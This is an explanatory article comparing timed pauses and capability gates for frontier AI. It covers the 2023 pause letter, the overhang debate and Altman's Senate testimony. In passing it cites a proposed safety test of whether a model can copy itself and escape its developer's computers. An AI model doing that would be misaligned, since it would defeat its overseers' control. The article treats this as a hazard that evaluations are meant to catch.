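# Timed Pauses and Capability-Gated Release in Frontier AI Development

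## What a timed pause and a capability gate are

A timed pause and a capability gate are two rules for holding back an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model. Under a timed pause, a developer stops training or releasing models until a given date or for a set period. Under a capability gate, a developer may not train a model further, or may not release it, until the model meets a stated safety condition. The condition can be a test result showing that the model lacks some dangerous ability, or evidence that the developer has adequate protections around a model that has it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued against a timed pause, which he called a "calendar clock pause", before the US Senate in 2023, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press.

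Both rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out computer tasks on their own. These abilities can also cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes criminals and state-linked attackers using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and models that can supply expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Safeguards lower the risk from a capable model, and include limits on who may use it, filters against misuse, monitoring, and protection against theft. They take time to build, and either kind of halt can provide that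 time.

In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter proposed the best-known timed pause, which never happened. They asked all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Some proposals are for much longer pauses. In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview in Nautilus, two researchers who co-wrote an October 2026 working paper described a stop on frontier training of perhaps ten years, which governments would enforce by limiting the kinds of chips that factories may make.

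Capability gates are mostly found in company policies. An early definition comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Under this definition, a developer writes down how much capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improve. The online essay *retroactive if then commitments* describes a shorter formula, the "if-then commitment", in which the developer halts if a model has capability X and resumes only once mitigations Y are in place. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

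People use the terms around the two rules loosely. A moratorium is a general halt by agreement or law, and it may end on a date, on a condition, or on neither. In the US Congress of 2025, however, "AI moratorium" usually meant a proposed ten-year bar on state AI laws, which senators voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). "Pacing the frontier" became a common phrase in 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level get built in a given jurisdiction. That is an aim, which a government could pursue with a timed pause, a capability gate or something else. Some people also reject the word "pause" while accepting some of the substance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,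 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it down.

### How a frontier model reaches the public

A halt can fall at several points in the making of a model, and it does something different at each.

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning an enormous body of text, images and other data. The model then learns general patterns from that data in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building it. Pretraining takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, often serves as a rough proxy for capability, which makes it a convenient way to define which training runs a pause covers. The Future of Life Institute, the think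 tank behind the open letter calling for a six-month pause, suggested in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a pause could cover every training run above some threshold of compute.

If a developer stops before pretraining, the more capable model never exists, so nobody can misuse or steal it. But nobody can test it either, so a gate at this point has to rest on indirect evidence, such as the previous model's results, a forecast of what the next one will be able to do, or the state of the developer's security.

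After pretraining, developers put the model through a second round of training, called post-training. They train it on narrower material, reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones, and alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Since the start of 2025, a growing share of the improvement in models has come from post-training and from giving models more compute while they work on an answer. A halt that covered only pretraining would therefore let a good deal of progress continue.

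A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, or help a person do it. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model fail or do harm before others do. A developer may then assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A gate needs at least one of these to establish whether the model meets the condition.

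Deployment means putting a model to use, either internally, within the company, or externally, by releasing it to customers. A halt on public release doesn't restrict internal use. This matters because a company can use its newest model to help build the next one, and outsiders learn little about how companies use models in-house. After an external release, a company can still switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. A halt on a model whose weights will be published is therefore useful only before release.

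By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had stopped at three of these points. It had delayed the pretraining of its next model and the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and it had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

### Four questions to ask of any halt

What stops? What triggers the stop? What ends it? Who decides?

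A pause often stops less than its headline suggests. The one proposed in the 2023 letter would not have affected existing products or most AI research. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use.

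The trigger for a gate is usually a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. A gate that triggers only when tests prove a dangerous ability will take effect later than one that triggers when tests cannot rule it out. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 followed the second, stricter standard. A timed pause usually starts by agreement, but a company could also begin a 180-day pause on the day a model crosses a threshold.

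So the two rules can agree on what stops and why. They differ mainly in their exit condition, which is what ends the halt. A timed pause ends after a set period, even if nothing about the model, the safeguards or the world has changed. A capability gate stays in place until somebody shows that the required condition holds, however long that takes. If two companies stopped the same kind of training run on the same day for the same reason, an observer would have to ask what would make each one start again to tell which rule it was following.

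A timed pause needs an authority to start it and perhaps to enforce it, but nobody has to judge when it is over, because the end date is set in advance. A gate needs someone to choose the test, run it, and rule on the result. The judge can be the developer, an outside evaluator, or a public agency. Under licensing, a developer needs an agency's permission to build or release a model, and the agency can withdraw that permission. So far developers have done most of the judging themselves, because most AI risk management is still voluntary. METR, which helped to shape the company policies, wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

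### Mixed rules

Many real proposals combine a timed pause with a condition, for example by setting a minimum period after which the pause ends only if the condition is met. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 in this way. It set a minimum delay of six weeks, and Amodei said that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. The actual restart date therefore depends on the company's own judgement.

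A gate can also include a waiting period. After a model passes its tests, the developer must still wait some days before a particular use, in case the tests missed problems. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, shorter than the one Amodei recommends, before it uses any new frontier model to improve its successors. On its own, such a wait is a short timed pause that restarts with every model. It becomes part of a gate when the developer must also meet a safety condition before that use.

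Another kind of pause starts when a condition is met and ends after a set time. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, calls this a "surgical pause". The leading developers would keep working until just before AI became dangerous, so that safety researchers would have the most advanced models to study. They would then stop for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allowed, so a two-year lead would permit a pause of slightly under two years. The weakness is that nobody may know how close the danger is or how long the lead is.

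The same account describes a "regulatory pause", which lasts until governments have set up an agency able to monitor frontier models. This pause has an exit condition, but it depends on an institution rather than on any particular model. Once the agency exists, it would run its own gates.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company plans to release a model on day 0. Without a good filter, the model can give a beginner step-by-step help with making a dangerous pathogen. On day 0, the company has only a rough filter that a determined user can bypass. A good filter will take either 90 or 270 days to finish, and nobody knows which. If the model has already been released by then, the company adds the good filter immediately.

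Under a 180-day pause, the model comes out on day 180 whether or not the filter is ready. If the filter takes 90 days, the model sits idle for 90 days after it is safe to release. If the filter takes 270 days, the public has the model for 90 days without adequate protection. A gate with a competent test avoids both problems because the model comes out when the filter is ready, on day 90 or day 270.

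Now suppose the evaluators test the rough filter on day 0, miss the way around it, and mistakenly pass the model. The model goes on sale that day, and the public is exposed for 90 or 270 days. In both cases the faulty gate does worse than the pause, which would have delayed the release by 180 days. The table also includes a mixed rule, under which the company must wait 180 days and then pass the test.

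| Rule | Filter takes 90 days | Filter takes 270 days |
|---|---|---|
| 180-day pause | Release on day 180; 90 idle days | Release on day 180; 90 exposed days |
| Gate, sound test | Release on day 90 | Release on day 270 |
| Gate, evaluators wrongly pass the model | Release on day 0; 90 exposed days | Release on day 0; 270 exposed days |
| 180 days, then a sound test | Release on day 180; 90 idle days | Release on day 270 |
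| 180 days, then evaluators wrongly pass the model | Release on day 180; 90 idle days | Release on day 180; 90 exposed days |

Whether the gate is safer than the pause depends on how reliable the test is. If the two durations are equally likely and the evaluators wrongly pass an inadequate filter with probability *p*, the gate produces an average of *p* × (90 + 270)/2 = 180*p* exposed days. The pause produces an average of (0 + 90)/2 = 45, regardless of the test. These averages are equal at *p* = 0.25, so the gate is safer if the evaluators wrongly pass an inadequate filter less than one time in four. The mixed rule averages 45*p* exposed days, fewer than either, but it also produces an average of 45 idle days, the same as the plain pause.

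The figure of one in four results only from the chosen numbers. Counting days also treats every exposed day alike, which is wrong if a single bad day is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the company publishes the model's weights, the pause fails completely in the 270-day case, because people can keep using the copies they already have without the filter that the company finishes later.

The example also holds the engineers' effort constant, but real rules would affect it. Under a gate, unlike a fixed date, a company can start selling sooner by meeting the requirement early, which gives it a reason to finish the filter quickly but also a reason to push for an easy test.

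### How each rule goes wrong

Someone has to choose the length of a timed pause before the relevant facts are known. According to Astral Codex Ten, most participants in the 2023 debate thought that developers would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a six-month pause might not have stopped anything. A pause can also end before the work it was meant to allow is finished. The Future of Life Institute conceded that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that the pause would help build the political will for them.

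The opposite worry is that a timed pause may not end on schedule. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the debate, pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering. If a legislature can renew a pause whenever it expires, when the pause ends depends on politics rather than on the date in the law.

A capability gate fails if its test gives the wrong result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Evaluators can release a dangerous model because they missed an ability, as in the example, or permanently hold back a harmless one because they saw danger where there was none. If an exit condition can't be measured, such as "until the model is safe", whoever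 interprets it decides when it has been met.

That makes the choice of judge as important as the choice of test. A developer that judges its own model has a financial stake in the result. A public agency doesn't, but its officials may be blamed for an accident and get little credit for a useful product. Barnett's other example was of regulators so strict that the activity they oversaw nearly stopped, as the building of nuclear plants did for several decades. A judge that strict would turn a capability gate into an indefinite ban, even if the gate was meant to open.

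## The six-month pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which made the idea of an AI pause famous, is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked every AI developer to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, at once and for "at least 6 months". The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange that quickly, governments should impose a moratorium, according to the letter.

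### A date and a condition

Besides the timed pause for which it is remembered, the letter contains a safety condition. The signatories wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence should be greater for systems with larger potential effects. In support, they cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and they argued that this point had come.

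The letter also called on the companies to use the pause to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI with independent experts. Outside experts would audit and oversee these protocols. Any system that followed them was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard taken from criminal trials. In a footnote, the institute cites a much weaker standard as precedent. Under the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, a system must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk".

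The letter does not connect the six months to the protocols. "At least" sets a minimum and no maximum, so the text can be read to mean that the halt continues until the protocols are ready. On that reading, it resembles Anthropic's delay of late 2026, which had a minimum period followed by a condition. The text can equally be read to mean that the companies may start again in late September, however far the protocols have got. The Future of Life Institute encouraged this second reading in its FAQ of 31 March, which dropped the "at least" and described the demand as a pause "for 6 months". Most of the argument that followed was about a six-month pause.

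### What the institute said to doubters

The institute suggested a compute threshold as its measure of "more powerful", but OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could have set the threshold at GPT-4's level without its help.

The Future of Life Institute said that only "a very small pool of actors" could train such a model, so few would have to stop. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system that may turn out to be uncontrollable. The second argument won't persuade a government that doubts the danger. The first holds only if the pause stays short, and the institute conceded that the governance work the letter called for, including new regulators, audits and liability rules, would take longer than six months.

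The institute also pointed to the moratorium on some genetic experiments in the 1970s as proof that scientists could stop and then resume.

### The case for a fixed period

In March 2023 no company had published a policy stating which test result would make it stop. Anthropic published one that September. Anyone demanding a capability gate would first have had to decide what to measure, how to measure it and where to set the limit, and the signatories would have struggled to agree on that. The letter lists fears ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation, and the institute acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with it completely. A fixed period requires no measurement, so people with different fears could support the same demand. The demand is also easy to state and remember, which matters a lot in a public campaign, and a company can't satisfy it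 by training its model to do well on a test.

The institute believed that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and it argued that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Suppose two companies would each gladly stop if the other did, but neither wants to stop alone. With a gate, whichever company passes first can resume first, so each has to worry that the other will pass, or claim to pass, a month earlier. With a common end date, both know from the start that neither will resume before then, and roughly how much they will lose by waiting.

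One weakness of this argument is that the letter's ceiling, though the same for everyone, would have stopped only companies that had already reached it. A company with a weaker model than GPT-4 could have kept training until it caught up, while OpenAI paused. OpenAI therefore had more to lose than its rivals, and its consent mattered most.

### The catch-up objection

The fullest debate about pausing took place in September 2023, just as the letter's six months ran out. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised it on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. In the announcement, *Debate series*, West (2023) thought the letter unlikely to stop anything but credited it with drawing attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk. The most discussed case against a pause came from Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, and much of it rests on a problem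 known in the field as overhang.

Chips and training methods keep improving during a pause on training. When the pause ends, a company can apply all of that improvement to its first new model, which may then be a bigger jump than any that would have occurred without the pause. Gradual progress lets researchers find faults in each model before the next one arrives, and a sudden jump removes that chance. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) estimates the hardware gains from the computing power that a given sum buys, which doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that trend holds and the pause doesn't cover chip development, AI systems will be at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty.

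At her rate, the same budget buys 2^(*T*/2.5) times as much computing after a shorter halt of *T* years. Better training methods add to this gain. If, purely for illustration, they double what a unit of computing achieves every year, the two gains together multiply what the budget achieves by 2^(*T*/2.5) × 2^*T*, or 2^(1.4*T*).

| Length of halt | Gain from chips alone, at Belrose's rate | Gain from chips and training methods |
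|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 years | 2.3 times | 18 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 128 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | about 16,000 times |

A company that trains a new model every six months on a constant budget moves up by a factor of 1.6 each time. After a five-year halt it could take ten of those steps at once. After a six-month halt it would take one, the same as if there had been no halt. At rates like these, a six-month pause would not end in the "one giant jump" that Astral Codex Ten describes even for a pause that short. The objection hardly applies to the letter's proposed pause, though it applies strongly to the much longer ones that some people wanted.

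The size of the problem depends heavily on the assumed rate of hardware improvement. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* imagined Nvidia releasing three generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last, so that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing. Belrose's rate gives 2.3 times as much over the same period. The commenter's figure is surely too high, because the fourfold gain was for running models rather than training them, and Nvidia had taken about two years per generation.

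### Replies to it

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions that must both hold for a cap on training to cause faster progress later. The cap must end suddenly or companies must find a way round it, and the companies must then be able to catch up with where they would have been.

Companies are unlikely to catch up fully after a pause, because they learn by doing. A very large training run goes better if the company did one a tenth of the size the year before. A pause also deprives companies of the revenue, investment, talent and AI research tools that newer models would have brought them. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere between a company jumping straight back to the old trend and merely resuming at its old speed, but doesn't claim to know where.

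The same uncertainty affects the other common complaint about pauses, that a careful developer who stops loses its lead to a careless one who doesn't. If companies can catch up completely after a pause, the careful developer regains its lead as soon as it restarts, but its next model will be a big jump. If they can only resume at their old speed, the careful developer avoids the jump but loses its lead. A critic can therefore make a moderate version of both complaints, but not the strongest version of both.

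Lifting the cap in stages would soften the jump. AI Impacts advised anyone proposing a cap to plan for what comes after it, and preferred a cap that rises gradually, or safety tests of each training run, to one that expires all at once. Belrose doubted that a gradual release would work, because the computing power companies could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a cap, and because she did not expect politicians to keep to a careful schedule. A capability gate has the same problem if the whole restriction ends as soon as the condition is met.

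Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, wanted a broader pause that would cover large training runs, the building of more hardware for them, and work on the new algorithms that would contribute most to them. Developers would then have much less accumulated progress to use when training resumed. But such a pause would be far harder to achieve because, as Belrose pointed out, the same chips go into consumer electronics and a wide range of commercial and scientific work.

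Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, gave the short answer "No". A later comment under the study described a possible exception in warship tonnage. The figures seem to show an overhang in the US navy between the world wars, when treaties limited naval building, and perhaps in the Italian navy, but not in those of the other great powers. A reader on the AI Impacts blog objected that most technologies wait on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may wait mainly on compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. The objection is fair, and few technologies resemble AI in this way. Without an outside halt on one of those few, the historical record can't settle much.

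*Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates two claims that people often conflate: that overhang makes a pause harmful, and that it makes a pause less useful than its length suggests. If catch-up is only partial, the second claim is easy to accept. Belrose needs the first, which requires the jump in capability after a pause to do more harm than the extra time did good. By her own account, returns on additional compute diminish fairly sharply, so 16 times the compute would yield far less than 16 times the capability.

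### The other disagreements in the forum debate

Belrose also argued that a pause would hold back alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Such research depends on trying ideas out and correcting them, and a pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. She thought the field had faced a similar limit before GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI to study and produced theories that have mostly aged badly.

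She also asked readers to judge the pause that real governments would adopt rather than an ideal one. She expected such a pause to leave out some countries, which would then try to get ahead. She predicted that the least cautious researchers would work for labs in those countries or go underground, while companies at home would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. The debate over when to end the pause would become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research. Even if a worldwide pause were possible, she would oppose it because she feared that the power needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

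David Manheim, a researcher at the nonprofit ALTER, replied under her post that she was attacking a straw man. He agreed that nobody could yet monitor an immediate temporary pause, much less enforce one, and that a single company or country that stopped alone would give an advantage to the least responsible developers. He also accepted that stopping for a while and then removing every limit would make a sudden jump more likely, but he said nobody in the debate was asking for that. He wanted governments to start at once on monitoring compute and applying existing law to AI, and to commit to building an international system that would allow only those powerful models "that are shown to be safe". He saw any pause before then as a stopgap.

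Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't ensure that anything follows it. If the international agreement never comes, the world is left with the partial, temporary pause she had warned about. Manheim thought this ignored the record of treaties. He cited nuclear arms control and the bans on human cloning and ozone-damaging CFCs, and said he could not think of many treaties that had backfired, although most achieve less than hoped. They disagreed about what governments would do, and the six months since the letter had given neither of them much evidence. Belrose's point also applies to the letter, which named a moratorium as the fallback without describing how to move from there to the regulators it proposed.

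Other participants wanted quite different things:

- Rob Bensinger would ideally have had a full stop. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with Manheim that a pause on large training runs was needed and that it should rest on a multilateral agreement.
- Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, considered an indefinite pause substantially worse than a brief one and probably harmful overall. He worried that campaigning for a pause in general terms would make the indefinite kind more likely.
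- Karnofsky, who wrote a month later, wanted a pause to end once it was clear how to go somewhat further at negligible catastrophic risk, and to begin again before the risk rose above that level. He thought it plausible that such stops and starts could go on for decades.

Nobody defended the six-month pause itself. Astral Codex Ten calls the letter a "watered-down compromise" that people signed to support one of the stronger positions behind it. After the debate, Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement came from different predictions rather than values. In his view, those who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and most of the pessimists were open to evidence that a particular system was safe. He also said Barnett had persuaded him that a simple fixed-length pause was more likely than he had thought.

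### What happened

The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, 27,565 by 5 May, and over 30,000 by September. Some of the earliest names were false, because people had shared the letter online before its planned release and pranksters added names until the institute improved its checks. The prominent signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and three researchers at Google's DeepMind. Emad Mostaque, who ran the well-known AI company Stability AI, also signed, but nobody who ran OpenAI, Google or Anthropic did. Mollman (2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not commit to a pause.

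No major developer announced a halt, and no government imposed the moratorium. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) said "the so-called pause was more like a firing gun" and listed Amazon's promise of up to $4 billion for Anthropic among the events of the six months. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July. But the investment boom had begun before the letter, and there is no sign that the letter caused it.

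Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, told The Guardian (2023) in September that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom", and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. In March, however, he had seen a coordinated global pause as the only chance of making the necessary changes, according to an EA Forum *Summary* of a podcast recorded a few hours before the letter came out. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reported that, although no pause followed, he considered the letter a success because it had made concern about AI respectable. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) similarly concluded that the organisers had lost the battle for a pause but might be winning a longer battle, since the letter had made it normal to voice deep fears about AI.

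By the time the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute was asking for licensing and did not propose a new date. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) recommended that developers should need a licence to deploy powerful systems, and should get one only by proving that the system is safe, secure and ethical. This is a capability gate, with a public agency deciding whether a system passes.

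Developers released models that were arguably stronger than GPT-4 within about a year of the letter. OpenAI released an improved version, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023. Google announced Gemini Ultra that December, with better scores than GPT-4's on most of the tests it reported, and released it to the public in February 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March and made similar claims.

The timing gives some support to the people in the forum debate who thought that a six-month pause would have stopped nothing. If Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 was accurate, OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to within six months, so it had no large run to interrupt. But Google said at its developer conference the same month that Gemini was still in training, so a pause until late September would have interrupted the training of at least one of the models that overtook GPT-4.

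## The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Eight weeks after the date on the pause letter, US senators questioned Sam Altman about it under oath. The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing, the first in a series on rules for AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. Marcus had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of the technology.

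Most of the questions were about elections, jobs, copyright, privacy and children. The pause came up late, in a second round, and the senators discussed it for only a few minutes. By then Altman and Marcus had both asked Congress for capability gates.

### The exchange about a pause

Hawley listed harms, from lost jobs to the manipulation of voters. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he then said that about 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development", and asked whether they were right. Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying that about 27,000 people had signed and that they wanted to stop only "systems like GPT-5". Hawley asked whether Marcus endorsed the six months. Marcus replied that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted a moratorium on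 deployment "until we have good safety cases", and wasn't sure that anyone needed to pause work on the next model.

When Hawley put the question to Altman next, Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, that it was not training GPT-5, and that it had no plans to start in the next six months. He thought the letter had the wrong frame and that audits, red teaming and safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training" were what mattered. He was not sure whether developers who paused for six months would then pause for another six or come up with some rules. He said OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had used for GPT-4, and he thought this was the right direction, "not a calendar-clock pause".

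Altman said there would be times when OpenAI found something it did not understand and needed to pause, but it had not reached that point. When Hawley asked whether he was comfortable with everything the existing technology might do, Altman narrowed his claim to training. He saw no reason not to train a new model, but he treated release differently because there was "all sorts of risky behavior" and OpenAI sometimes had to pull things back.

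*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush version that Tech Policy Press put online the day of the hearing, runs Altman's replies into Hawley's questions and attributes the whole passage to Hawley. The official record attributes the replies to Altman, and the wording supports this, since the speaker says "we" when referring to the company that trained GPT-4. The rush version also omits Altman's last remark on the subject. After saying that OpenAI saw nothing dangerous enough to stop it from training the next model, he added, "But that may happen." Hendrix did warn readers to check quotations against the video.

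The pause that Altman expected was roughly a capability gate. It would begin when OpenAI found something, rather than on a set date, and presumably end when OpenAI understood it. But he named no threshold, test or outside judge. His statement about GPT-5 also fell short of the public, verifiable halt that the letter's signatories wanted, because OpenAI could change its plans and its rivals had no way of checking them.

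Montgomery said that the industry should use the time to put ethics and responsible technology first, "as opposed to pausing development". Hawley asked whether a pause wouldn't help with that by giving people time to develop safety standards. Montgomery replied that she wasn't sure how practical a pause was, but that safety protocols should certainly be a priority.

### Does "what then?" defeat a timed pause?

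Altman's question suggests a dilemma. Suppose developers stop because nobody can yet show that a model beyond GPT-4 would be safe. If nobody can show it after six months either, developers must start again still unable to show that the model would be safe, or extend the pause, in which case six months was never its real length. If somebody can show it by then, that evidence, much more than the date, is the reason to start again.

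The letter had called on developers and outside experts to write shared safety protocols during the pause. Altman asked whether the industry would come up with rules "then", as though that work would begin only after the pause ended. His argument is a good one against a pause in which nothing happens, but the letter had not proposed that. Hawley's question to Montgomery was the natural reply to Altman. Montgomery's doubt about practicality didn't answer it, and nobody else at the hearing took it up.

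Even with a work plan, the protocols might be only half finished in the sixth month. An exit condition would address this. For example, developers would resume after six months if outside auditors had accepted the protocols, and otherwise wait until they did. This would answer Altman, but it also concedes a good deal to him because it makes the rule partly a capability gate.

Time can also be valuable because of how other people use it. Altman had said something close to this about an hour earlier, when Senator Chris Coons of Delaware asked how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release. He explained that OpenAI releases its models step by step, partly to give people and institutions "time to come to grips with this technology". Building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well, he said. He meant this as a reason to keep releasing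 models. It is a good argument against secrecy, but the pause did not require secrecy. Under the letter's terms, GPT-4 would have stayed on sale. The public would have had six more months of experience with it before anything stronger arrived, and Congress would have had six more months to write rules.

A gate also doesn't ensure that anybody knows how to retrain a model that fails its test or build better safeguards for it. If neither can be done, the developer has to give the model up. Marcus wanted to hold back mass deployment until there were good safety cases, so his moratorium would have had no end if nobody could write one. He seems to have seen this problem, because he also asked Congress to fund research into making AI safer and more trustworthy.

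### "Nobody's pausing"

The two senators who spoke against a pause gave different reasons from Altman's. Blumenthal said that the rest of the world's scientists would not wait and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. He wanted safeguards, but would be "very, very worried" about "a flat stop sign". Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey said that "nobody's pausing" and that a pause would not happen because no enforcement body could force one. Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic, and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to how serious the problems were.

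Booker's remark was right as a prediction, but it is weaker as an objection to timed pauses in particular, because no American agency could have made OpenAI pass a safety test in May 2023 either. The lack of such an agency was a bigger problem for the pause only because the pause was supposed to begin at once, whereas Congress could set up an agency before introducing a gate. Booker favoured federal rules for AI and compared AI with cars, which several federal agencies regulate.

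Altman's testimony suggests that enforcement was less hopeless than Booker thought. He told Booker that only a few companies would be able to build leading-edge models, and that he saw some benefit in having few to watch. Hendrix records that Altman had earlier told Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois that the United States could set standards that other countries would need to work with, because of the chip supply chain and American power over the companies. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, as a precedent. Altman was arguing for common safety standards, but inspectors who can detect a company training a large model without a licence can also detect training that takes place during a pause.

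Blumenthal's worry about rivals applies to any rule that slows American companies. When a senator asked Altman about the dangers of a new agency, the first one he named was that it could slow American industry so much that China or somebody else made faster progress. A six-month pause at least limits how long the delay lasts, while a capability gate sets no such limit.

"Without militating for any sort of pause", Marcus answered Blumenthal by distinguishing research, which America surely needed to keep up with foreign rivals, from deployment "at really massive scale". He said a company could release a model to a million or ten million people, but not to 100 million or a billion. Foreign competitors would gain little from this rule, because American laboratories would keep working. But the stronger model would still exist, with whatever dangers come from theft or from its use inside the company,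 and a developer that couldn't sell it widely would have less money for the next one.

### The gates that the witnesses proposed

The clearest proposals came in reply to Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it to kill everyone. He then asked each witness to propose two or three reforms in plain English.

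Altman proposed:

1. A new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", could take the licence away, and would ensure that companies met safety standards.
2. A set of safety standards built on dangerous-capability evaluations, with specific tests that a model must pass before its developer deploys it. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
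3. Independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency would say whether the model met the stated thresholds.

Marcus asked for a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out. He said somebody had to have looked at a product before it reached 100 million people. His second proposal was a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and have the authority to recall them. His third was funding for research.

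The two men differed over when their gates should take effect. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, rather than for what models could already do. His gate would therefore have held back nothing in 2023. Marcus thought an external agency should already be reviewing releases. He cited Auto-GPT, a free program that other developers built in the weeks after OpenAI let ChatGPT use outside tools. It gave a model access to the internet and to source code, and Marcus said it frightened him.

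Altman also wanted to exempt small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects. When Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked him to draw the line, he said that a compute threshold would be easiest, though officials would have to revise it as better algorithms got more out of the same computing power. He preferred a capability threshold, which would be harder to apply but more accurate. He suggested that the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, or to help create new biological agents, might count. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can only measure these abilities once there is a model to test. A capability threshold could therefore determine which models need approval for release, but not which companies need permission to start training.

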